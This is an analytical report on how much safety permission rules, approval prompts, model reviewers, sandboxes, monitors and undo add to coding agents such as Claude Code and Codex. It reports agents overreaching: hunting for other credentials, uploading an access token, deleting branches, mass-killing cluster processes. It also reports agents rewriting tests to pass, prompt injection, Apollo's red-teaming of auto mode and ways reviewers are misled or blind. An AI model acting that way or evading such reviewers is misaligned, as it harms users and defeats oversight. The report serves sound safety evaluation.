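# Do permissions, approvals and monitoring make language model agents safer?

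## Language model agents and the safeguards around them

A language model agent is a language model that acts through tools. A chatbot returns text for a person to use, whereas an agent can read files, run commands, edit code and fetch web pages, repeatedly choosing an action and using the result to choose the next. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are the main kind. They often run on a person's own computer with that person's access rights, so a bad action can destroy work or leak a password. The companies that build agents have therefore added many safeguards: rules about what an agent may do, enclosed environments, requests for approval, automated reviewers, monitors and ways to undo actions. It is much less clear how much safety these add beyond the model's own good behaviour.

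### One task through the loop

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a developer who types "fix the failing tests", and breaks the work into six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read those files, edit them, and run the tests again. The model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one, rather than following an order scripted in advance.

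Every step works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for OpenAI's agent. A program called the harness (sometimes called scaffolding) builds a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the computer and the developer's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the developer, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run the test suite in this folder".

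At this point the model has only produced text, and nothing has happened to the computer. The harness reads the text, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One turn can contain hundreds of these calls. In Anthropic's words, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

### Where the safeguards stand

Most safeguards act after the model requests a command and before the harness runs it. The others act while the command runs or after it finishes.

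| Safeguard | When it acts | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | Before the action | Fixed code |
| Approval prompt | Before the action | A person |
| Model reviewer | Before the action | A separate model call |
| Sandbox | During the action | Fixed code, usually in the operating system |
| Monitor | After an action, while the session continues | Usually a model, sometimes a simple count |
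| Undo | After the action | Fixed code keeps the copies; a person or the agent chooses to restore them |

Suppose that halfway through the repair the model attributes the failures to a folder of old test data and generates a command to delete the folder. The harness first compares the command with its permission rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks first for a matching rule that forbids the action, then for one that requires the user's approval, then for one that allows it. It applies the first match, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrow exception. Such rules take little computation and are predictable, but they match the wording of a command rather than its effects.

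When the rules require approval for a command, a prompt shows it to the developer and waits for an answer. The developer can approve the command once or choose not to be asked again, in which case the harness saves a new rule that applies to every later session in that project.

At this point, a separate model call can take the developer's place, reviewing the proposed action and allowing or blocking it. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the main agent keeps the same sandbox and limits, and only the reviewer of its requests to go beyond them changes. Current versions of Claude Code use a model reviewer by default in interactive terminal sessions, so a developer who keeps the default settings will rarely see an approval prompt.

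Of the six safeguards, only the sandbox can still stop the deletion once it has started. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to block writes outside the project folder and connections to unapproved network addresses. The same limits apply to any program the command starts. This sandbox would allow the deletion of the old test data because the data is inside the project folder. It would block a command to delete the developer's photographs, which are outside the folder, however the model worded the command.

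The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex cover only some of the tools an agent can use. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin teaching slides, warns students that Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. It confines shell commands but not the agent's built-in file tools. Codex's sandbox is on by default, but Bolin notes that it applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

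The UT Austin slides reduce this to two questions: what the agent can touch and when it must ask. OpenAI gives each question its own setting in Codex. Monitors and undo deal with what happens after an action has gone through, which neither setting covers. A monitor reviews what the agent has done, often as a sequence, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two modest examples in Claude Code. In the first, the harness counts blocked actions, and after three in a row or twenty in a session it stops the model and calls in the person. In the second, when a helper agent finishes a delegated task, a model reads the helper's full action history before the results go back and attaches a warning if something looks wrong.

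Undo is the most basic of the six safeguards. Claude Code copies a file before editing it, so the developer can restore the earlier version. This cannot reverse a change to a remote database or a live website, or make a leaked password secret again.

### Four ways an agent comes to do harm

Anthropic's account of auto mode sorts dangerous actions by their cause. The most common theme in the company's incident log is what this report calls overreach. The agent interprets the user's goal correctly but goes beyond what the user authorised in trying to achieve it. In one case, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking for access, began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Overreach is hard to catch because the action looks like competent problem-solving.

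Agents can also do damage through honest mistakes, when they have the facts wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. In one report, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory on many systems.

The third cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, a project file or a bug report, and the agent follows them instead of doing the user's task. In one case collected by Zhong and colleagues, text on a web page led an agent to leak secrets.

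Last, a model might pursue a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, the company wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for this behavior.

Anthropic holds that the defence is the same in all four cases, which is to block the action. That seems right as far as it goes, since blocking a deletion prevents it whatever prompted it. But a safeguard needs different information for different causes. To recognise overreach, a reviewer must work out what the user meant, which the command alone doesn't show. With an honest mistake, the agent has no reason to flag the action, and a reviewer who shares its false belief will approve it, so being able to undo the action is more valuable here than another opinion. Injection involves an attacker who can study the defence and try again, so a low failure rate last month is weaker evidence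 about next month than it would be for accidents.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Computer security named the relevant ideas long before language models existed. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), stated the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprints the page for a university security course. The original reasoning suits agents well because the principle is meant chiefly to limit damage from accidents and errors, which can occur without malicious intent.

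Agents tend to start with more access than they need. As Zhong and colleagues point out, an agent on a local machine operates with the user's own privileges, so a developer who wants one test fixed gives it access to everything they can open. Narrowing that access takes deliberate work. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI does some of this for its own staff, with a network policy that lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

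The other idea, the reference monitor, is three years older. Anderson (1972) proposed it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The worry was a malicious user with legitimate access, whom defences around the machine would not stop. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach any data, program or device against a list of what that program's user may do. It must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

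Few agent safeguards would meet Anderson's conditions. Permission rules in a harness have trouble meeting the second. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the same files can be reached through built-in file tools or shell commands, and a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. An operating-system sandbox comes closer, but only for the programs it encloses. A model reviewer fails the third condition because nobody can examine a large neural network completely; one can only sample its decisions. Anderson considered sampling inadequate. According to the study, if a team of hired attackers fails to break in, one can conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown".

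That standard is meant for military secrets, and a safeguard that fails it can still prevent many accidents. But it explains why security engineers put little weight on an instruction in a prompt. Suppose the developer writes "never delete anything outside the test folder". This gives the model more text to take into account, alongside the task, the error messages and anything an attacker has planted, but it does not remove any of the agent's access or add a check that its actions must pass. Anthropic tells users that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows.

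Instructions fail in at least two ways that involve no attacker. First, the model may read a rule and disregard it. One agent in the reports gathered by Zhong and colleagues wrote afterwards that it becomes absorbed in the problem and will "skip the step of checking the rules". Second, when a session grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness replaces the early part with a summary, which can omit the rule. A better model would help with the first problem, but it still could not follow a rule missing from the summary.

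Instructions are still useful. Codex enforces its sandbox but also describes it to the model in the prompt, presumably so that the agent wastes less time attempting actions the sandbox will block. But instructions depend on the model's good behaviour to work.

### The harness or the model?

People who build and study agents disagree about where safety mostly comes from. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should evaluate safety in the harness, over the whole course of a run, because the harness determines which actions are available, who may invoke them and when the run stops. An agent can return a correct and harmless answer after opening records it should not have opened, and a test that checks only the answer will count the run as a success.

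Another argument is that the model that proposes an action should not also judge it, because developers train and instruct that model to finish the task. OpenAI acknowledges that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Anthropic's incident log describes cases in which its own capable models, working for the company, deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster and attempted changes to a production database.

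The opposing position is that safety comes mostly from a well-behaved model, while safeguards add friction, create false confidence or do little. The arguments for it are scattered and come mostly from people who build or use the safeguards. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, and it worries about approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Sandboxes that block legitimate work lead to repeated requests to step outside them, and Zhong and colleagues found that these requests prompt some users to turn the sandbox off.

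Permission rules can give users false confidence. The UT Austin slides open with common student misconceptions, including the belief that a rule against one deletion command means the agent can never delete their files. The instructor's own laptop automatically approves every shell command except about twenty forbidden ones, but the instructor tells students not to start this way. According to the slides, this setup is tolerable because "the compensating controls are habits, not the config". Those habits are saving all work to a remote copy and reading through changes.

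I would not put much weight on either the 93% acceptance rate or the laptop example. A high acceptance rate could mean that people had stopped reading, or that the model almost never proposed anything bad. The instructor is not only trusting the model but also relies on a remote copy of everything, which is a form of undo that the harness does not supply.

The opposing claim by Liu and colleagues, that harness design "sets the upper bound of safe deployment", is also incomplete, because an upper bound doesn't show how much of the safety comes from the model. For example, an agent that repairs code must be able to edit it, and some agents told to make failing tests pass have rewritten the tests. Both kinds of edit change files inside the project and are easy to undo if someone notices. A permission rule that allows the repair will usually also allow rewriting the tests, which leaves the choice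 to the model. By contrast, a sandbox can stop a command from wiping the home directory even when the model is wrong to run it.

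## How to measure the safety a safeguard adds

The safety a safeguard adds is the amount it reduces expected harm when the same model does the same tasks for the same users. This comparison separates the safety that comes from the harness from the safety that comes from the model. Usually only one of the two situations happens, either with the safeguard or without it, so evaluators have to estimate the harm in the other.

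The safety a safeguard adds also depends on what it replaces. Anthropic found that the model reviewer in Claude Code let through 17% of dangerous actions in a test on real cases. That is much safer than running with every check switched off, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is arguably less safe than having a user read each approval prompt carefully.

### The four factors of expected harm

Expected harm over some period, such as a month, is the product of four numbers:

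**H = N × a × m × s**

- N is the number of actions the agent attempts.
- a is the rate of dangerous attempts, meaning the share of those actions that are dangerous.
- m is the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that the safeguard lets through. With no safeguard, m is 1.
- s is the average severity of the dangerous actions that get through, in money, hours of repair or any other unit that stays the same across the comparison.

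Measuring a or m requires someone to decide which actions are dangerous, and reviewers disagree about this. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 agent actions three times, playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. It labeled 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one. Two teams with those attitudes could report quite different miss rates from the same log.

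The average in s also needs care, because it covers only the actions that get through. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions. Nine would each take an hour to repair and the tenth would take 91 hours. A safeguard that stops the nine small ones has a miss rate of 10%, but it prevents only nine of the 100 hours of repair. Real harm may well be this lopsided. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

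A safeguard can change any of the four factors. Permission rules and model reviewers mainly lower m, while the ability to undo actions lowers s. A safeguard can also lower a, since an agent that knows about its sandbox may attempt fewer forbidden actions, or raise it if the agent responds to an obstacle by looking for a worse route. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The model reviewer stopped it. The original obstacle was an ordinary error, but a block puts the agent in much the same position, so Claude Code sends each refusal with an instruction not to work around it.

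### When people hand over more work

N is the easiest factor to forget. If a safeguard makes people more comfortable with an agent, they may let it do more. The following example uses invented numbers for a developer whose agent makes one dangerous attempt per thousand actions.

| | No safeguard | Safeguard, same use | Safeguard, five times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per month (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
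| Rate of dangerous attempts (a) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Miss rate (m) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Repair time per dangerous action (s) | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Total harm (H) | 10 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Harm per action | 36 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

If the developer uses the agent five times as much, repairs take as long as before, even though each action is five times safer. The safeguard still adds safety under the definition above, because 5,000 actions without it would have led to 50 hours of repairs. The developer may also think the result is worthwhile, since the agent now does five times the work. A colleague whose files are on the same server might disagree, because they are as likely to lose their files as before and get none of the benefit.

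If a safeguard has a miss rate of m, use of the agent can grow by a factor of 1/m before total harm returns to its original level, provided that the new tasks are no more dangerous than the old ones. A miss rate of 17%, for example, allows nearly sixfold growth. But the new tasks may be more dangerous, because people who trust an agent more tend to give it access to more valuable things.

Some evidence suggests that people trust agents more over time. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns rather than 5%, so they had partly replaced approving actions beforehand with interrupting the agent as it worked. These figures don't isolate the effect of any safeguard, and people who stay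 for 750 sessions probably differ from those who leave.

Anthropic also reports that, among business customers, people who use the model reviewer submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. If the reviewer caused that difference, it has raised N, but the most productive teams may also have adopted it first.

### Two safeguards in a row

When an action has to pass two safeguards, the combined miss rate is:

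**m = m1 × m(2 given 1)**

The first term is the share of dangerous actions that the first safeguard misses. The second term is the share of those missed actions that the second safeguard also misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the simpler rule of multiplying the safeguards' separate miss rates, which most arguments for layered defences rely on. Under this rule, two safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 1%. This is correct only if they fail independently, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss an action the first missed than any other dangerous action.

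Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the assumption that safeguards fail independently, using 560 agent actions that a safeguard ought to block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened for 5.2% of the actions, or 29. So one judge missed about half of the actions that the other had missed, compared with a tenth of the actions overall. Pairing one of the judges with a set of 174 fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and the judge together missed 1.3%, almost exactly the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

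Using judges from different companies did not help in Yang's data, where a judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek overlapped about as much as two from the same company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. This rate was higher for more accurate models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges provided about as much information as two independent judges.

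Part of the overlap may come from difficulty rather than from anything the models share. Some dangerous actions look harmless to almost any reviewer, and those are the ones that get past the first check. Yang estimated that difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method. The cause hardly matters when choosing safeguards, because the combined miss rate is the same either way.

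Engineers who protect fuel depots and chemical plants have long dealt with this problem. After a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at Buncefield in England in 2005, British regulators asked companies to calculate the combined strength of their protections. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, call layers sufficiently independent if a failure in one cannot cause a failure in another. A second alarm fails this test if both alarms rely on the same valve, and may fail it if the same busy operator has to answer both. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined seven such calculations. Some assumed that the parts of a failure were independent, which could have made the failures that start an accident look unrealistically rare.

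Agent safeguards also share parts, so they can fail together. Two permission rules in one harness both fail when a command takes a path that the harness doesn't check. A person and a model reviewer may both read the same innocent-looking command. In an experiment by Anthropic, people caught very few of the dangerous commands that the model reviewer had missed.

A weak safeguard adds little safety, even if it is independent of the others. Yang's rules missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which the rules did not cover. Improving a safeguard can also leave the whole system no safer. When Yang added a pack of cloud rules, the rule layer's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the extra rules caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. The miss rate a vendor measures for its product in isolation is therefore a poor guide to what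 the product adds to an existing system.

### False alarms when danger is rare

Any safeguard can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate. For example, the quick first stage of Anthropic's reviewer missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage rechecks the actions that the first stage flags. With both stages running, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%, though that miss rate was measured on only 52 dangerous actions.

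When dangerous actions are rare (have a low base rate), most of the actions that even quite a good reviewer blocks can be harmless. Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which one is dangerous. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the reviewer will block about 40 of the 9,999 harmless actions, and it has an 83% chance of catching the dangerous one. On average, only about one block in fifty is correct.

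The first stage alone would have produced about 850 false blocks on the same actions and caught 0.93 dangerous ones on average. Using it instead of both stages would add roughly 7,800 false blocks for each additional dangerous action caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm at stake. Turan counts a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and at that ratio the two-stage version is much better here. On Turan's own test set, though, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, and under the same weighting the best policy was to send almost everything to a person. A team that tunes a reviewer on a set with so many dangerous actions can easily make it far too cautious for ordinary work.

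Axelsson (1999) made this argument about alarms for computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector catches all 20 but also flags one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms will be real. If it flags one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% will be real. Axelsson believed that a security officer would quickly learn to ignore such a detector.

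If reviewers miss more as they handle more requests, false alarms from one safeguard raise the miss rate of the next. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. When the guard sent 64% of actions to this reviewer, 42% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when it sent every action. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people, so the simulation shows that more oversight can make a system less safe, but not at what point this happens in practice.

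False blocks are less disruptive when the agent deals with them itself. According to Anthropic, Claude Code usually retries once after a false block and then finds another way to do the task. Forty such blocks in 10,000 actions may be tolerable.

The same arithmetic weakens a common kind of evidence, the share of sessions in which a safeguard blocks something. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its business customers, include a block, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". If a typical session there sent 26 actions to the reviewer, and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous. Someone would have to read the blocked actions to know whether the reviewer had stopped anything dangerous.

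### What a record of no failures can prove

Companies sometimes report that a safeguard did not fail during a test. The rule of three is a simple way to judge such a result. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n. With a failure rate of p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

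*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to doctors when surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. It works well for more than about 30 trials. A safeguard that stops all of 100 dangerous actions could still have a miss rate of 3%. In one of Yang's three collections, none of the 129 dangerous actions got past both the rules and a judge. That result is compatible with a combined miss rate of anywhere from zero to 2.3%, a range too wide to show whether the safeguards are independent or overlap.

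The rule also assumes that results are independent, but repeated runs of the same attack tend to end the same way. If testers write 50 attacks and run each ten times, treating the 500 results as independent gives an upper limit of 0.6%. If all ten runs of each attack always ended the same way, the test would have only 50 independent results, and the limit would be 6%. Limits calculated this way don't cover an attacker who studies the safeguard and writes a new attack.

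The trials that matter for estimating m are the dangerous actions an agent attempts, not all its actions. If 30,000 ordinary actions cause no harm, the rate of harmful actions, a × m, is probably below one in 10,000. This reveals very little about m, because the agent may have attempted only one or two dangerous actions, or none. The result also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence on the harms of medical treatments, raises the same issue. A leaked password, for example, may go unnoticed for months and be counted as no harm until someone discovers it.

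### "The safeguard blocked a deletion"

Much of the public evidence for agent safeguards is anecdotal. In one example from Anthropic, Claude tried during a long session to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small units in which a computing cluster runs programs). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. A model reviewing Claude's commands flagged them before they ran.

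The story shows that a capable model attempted this, so a is above zero, and that the reviewer can recognise at least one serious case. We would need three more facts to estimate the added safety from it.

One question is whether harm would have followed without the safeguard. The training jobs may have saved their progress a few minutes earlier, or the cluster may have had its own protection against mass deletion. In another case, Claude tried to put a report on a public website. The report would have been exposed as soon as the upload finished, so the reviewer very probably prevented a leak.

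Measuring the safety a reviewer adds requires counting the dangerous actions it missed as well as those it caught. A single report of a catch could come from a reviewer that catches 90% of dangerous actions or one that catches 10%. Likewise, a single deletion that slipped through does not show that a safeguard is useless.

The last is what a better model would have done. In the invented example above, with 1,000 actions a month, the safeguard saved eight hours of repairs. If a new model made a tenth as many dangerous attempts, the same safeguard with the same miss rate would save 48 minutes. Stories about an old model therefore tend to overstate how much safety a safeguard adds to a newer one, unless people give the better model riskier work.

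### Rival explanations of an apparent gain

Before-and-after figures are better evidence than anecdotes, but they can also mislead. Suppose a company introduces a safeguard and harmful incidents per thousand sessions fall by half. The safeguard may have caused the drop, or one of the following may have happened.

| Rival explanation | What would produce the apparent gain | What would help to rule it out |
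|---|---|---|
| A better model | The agent makes fewer dangerous attempts | Fixing the model version in both conditions |
| Easier tasks | The agent works where there is less to break | Using the same tasks in both conditions |
| Different users | Careful people adopt the safeguard first | Assigning users at random |
| Changed detection | The harm continues, but fewer cases are counted | Counting harm in the same way throughout |
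| A test set the builders had seen | The safeguard handles familiar cases well | Testing on cases the builders never saw |

Model changes can be hard to notice. Yang requested one version of Claude for one of the judges, but a different version answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was the log field recording which model had replied. Without that field, a researcher would have attributed any resulting difference to something else.

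Tasks and users often change at the same time. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew until January 2026 and then shortened somewhat. Anthropic suggests that they shortened because its user base had doubled within weeks and because people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work, but it could not separate the two effects. A safeguard launched that January would have seemed to affect almost any measure, even if it had done nothing.

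A safeguard's measured detection rate can change with the counting rule alone. One of Yang's judges often answered "review", which passes the decision to a person. The judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if "review" counts as a catch, but 9.8% if it counts as a failure to stop the action. This choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right choice depends on whether someone is available to review the actions and how well they do it.

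Decades ago, Axelsson objected to a trial of intrusion detectors whose developers had practised on data very similar to the test data. The rules in Yang's study missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the two collections their developers had used to tune or patch them, but 52.9% in the collection held back. Much of that gap probably reflects unfamiliar subject matter rather than memorised cases, but the 6% figure still greatly underestimates the miss rate in the new setting. A fairer test keeps some cases secret from the developers. After Anthropic had strengthened its reviewer against attacks supplied by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, Apollo tested it on a separate set that Anthropic had never had access to. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

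## Automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each have a model reviewer, called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. The two reviewers differ in which actions they check and how much they get to read, and both choices affect what they miss.

### How auto mode decides

Suppose again that an agent repairing tests wants to delete a folder of old test data. In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules that forbid an action or require a prompt, as usual. It then allows any action that matches one of the user's allow rules, and any tool that cannot change anything, such as file search.

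Some allow rules are broad enough to make a reviewer pointless. A rule that allows every Python command, for example, lets the agent run anything it can write in Python. Auto mode suspends such rules but keeps narrow ones. Anthropic warns in its documentation that even a narrow rule can let a destructive command through unreviewed, because whoever wrote the rule may not have foreseen every option the command accepts.

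Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead without review. Anthropic allows this because developers can inspect and reverse the edits through version control, software that stores successive versions of a project. This works only if someone saved a version before the edit.

Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and tasks the agent gives to helper agents. The deletion is a shell command, so the reviewer checks it.

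In the quick first stage of the review, the model answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags the deletion, the second stage gives the model the same material and asks it to reason before deciding.

Both stages follow a written policy. In the current version, the reviewer always blocks some actions, mainly sending private data to outsiders. It also blocks a longer list of destructive actions unless an exception applies or the user asked for that exact action. For example, a user who says "force-push this branch" has authorised the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but a user who says "clean up the repo" has not. By default, the reviewer trusts only the project folder and the remote repositories linked to it. Companies can extend this trust to their other servers by describing them in plain language.

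A separate scanner checks web pages, files and command outputs for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but leaves the text in place. An attacker therefore has to get past the scanner, divert the agent from its task, and get it to propose an action that the reviewer mistakes for something the user wanted.

After repeated blocks, Claude Code turns to the user, as described earlier, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and mark one to be retried. If the reviewer returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

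### What the reviewer does not read

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls. The harness withholds from it all the agent's explanations and tool outputs.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It removes tool outputs because attackers plant instructions there. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the reviewer became worse at catching real overreach. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and tool outputs gave the lowest miss rate, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

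The drawback is that the reviewer often cannot identify what a command refers to. If an agent cancels job 123, the reviewer cannot distinguish a number the agent found in a list of the user's jobs from one it made up.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had nine models judge the same recorded actions with and without tool outputs. When the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models missed 60% of wrongful cancellations without the outputs and 4% with them. When the request was vague, the outputs did not help overall, and the models missed 58% without them and 62% with them. The outputs contained no attacks, so the comparison shows the downside of Anthropic's choice but not the benefit.

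Anthropic has since restored a little of the missing context. For example, the reviewer now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work runs.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex runs actions inside its sandbox without review. If the agent needs to reach the network or change a file outside the sandbox, it asks for permission to leave it, and Auto-review decides whether to grant it.

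| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions that no rule allows, except edits inside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, and some calls to outside tools |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, project instructions, tool calls | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and their outputs |
| Repeated blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session bring in the user | Three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews end the turn |

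In the running example, the test data is inside the project, so Codex would normally delete it without any review. When Codex does send an action to its reviewer, the reviewer can look up where a job number came from and run read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. If the reviewer denies an action, the user can approve one retry, but the reviewer assesses the retry too and can deny it again.

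*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720.

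This shows a large gain in convenience but little about safety. In another test, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that OpenAI's own staff had approved. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of 720 harmless requests, so all seven denials in the snapshot could be false alarms. The snapshot also doesn't show whether any of the 713 approved actions did harm, or any of the 9,280 that nobody reviewed.

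### The companies' own tests

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on three collections of actions. The 0.4% false alarm rate given earlier comes from 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised, the reviewer missed 5.7%. The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from the 52 real cases of overreach.

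That 17% is about nine dangerous actions that the reviewer let through. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

The interval is also valid only if the 52 cases are typical of all overreach, and they may not be. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. The company also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the reviewer should read, which probably makes the reviewer look somewhat better than it is.

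In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. It might, for example, take a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

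OpenAI tested Auto-review mainly on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching actions. It also denied 99.3% of actions that followed from prompt injections and involved remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads to outsiders. That rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block.

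These results don't establish that Auto-review misses 10% of overreach and auto mode 17%. OpenAI wrote its cases, and its post does not give the number of them, whereas Anthropic took its 52 from real sessions. Both companies have also changed their reviewers since.

None of these tests covers a model that conceals what it is doing. Trębacz and colleagues write that people should not regard Auto-review as protection against such a model, because it could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. Anthropic's reviewer ignores the agent's stated reasons, so a false explanation would not help the agent, but a harmful action that looks ordinary could still pass.

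### Apollo's attacks on auto mode

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checking whether auto mode would block them. It then gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened auto mode's reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

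That overall figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so part of the fall could come from narrow fixes to known attacks. On the held-out attacks, which are a better test, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

If the held-out set also started at a 12% miss rate, catching half of the missed attacks would bring it down to 6%. The new misses would add back nearly two points, for a final rate of about 8%. So most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but the changes also caused new misses that cancelled almost a third of the gain. Retesting only the old misses would not have revealed the new ones.

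Apollo had to use the same attacks on both versions to compare them, so nobody had rewritten the attacks to defeat the stronger reviewer. According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the pilot aimed to develop methods for this kind of testing. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

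### Vague requests

The first independent test gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine maintenance such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. Each request has a clear goal but leaves something else vague, such as which items the agent may touch. In one, the agent is told to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but not whose files they are. According to the answer key, it may delete only the user's own files.

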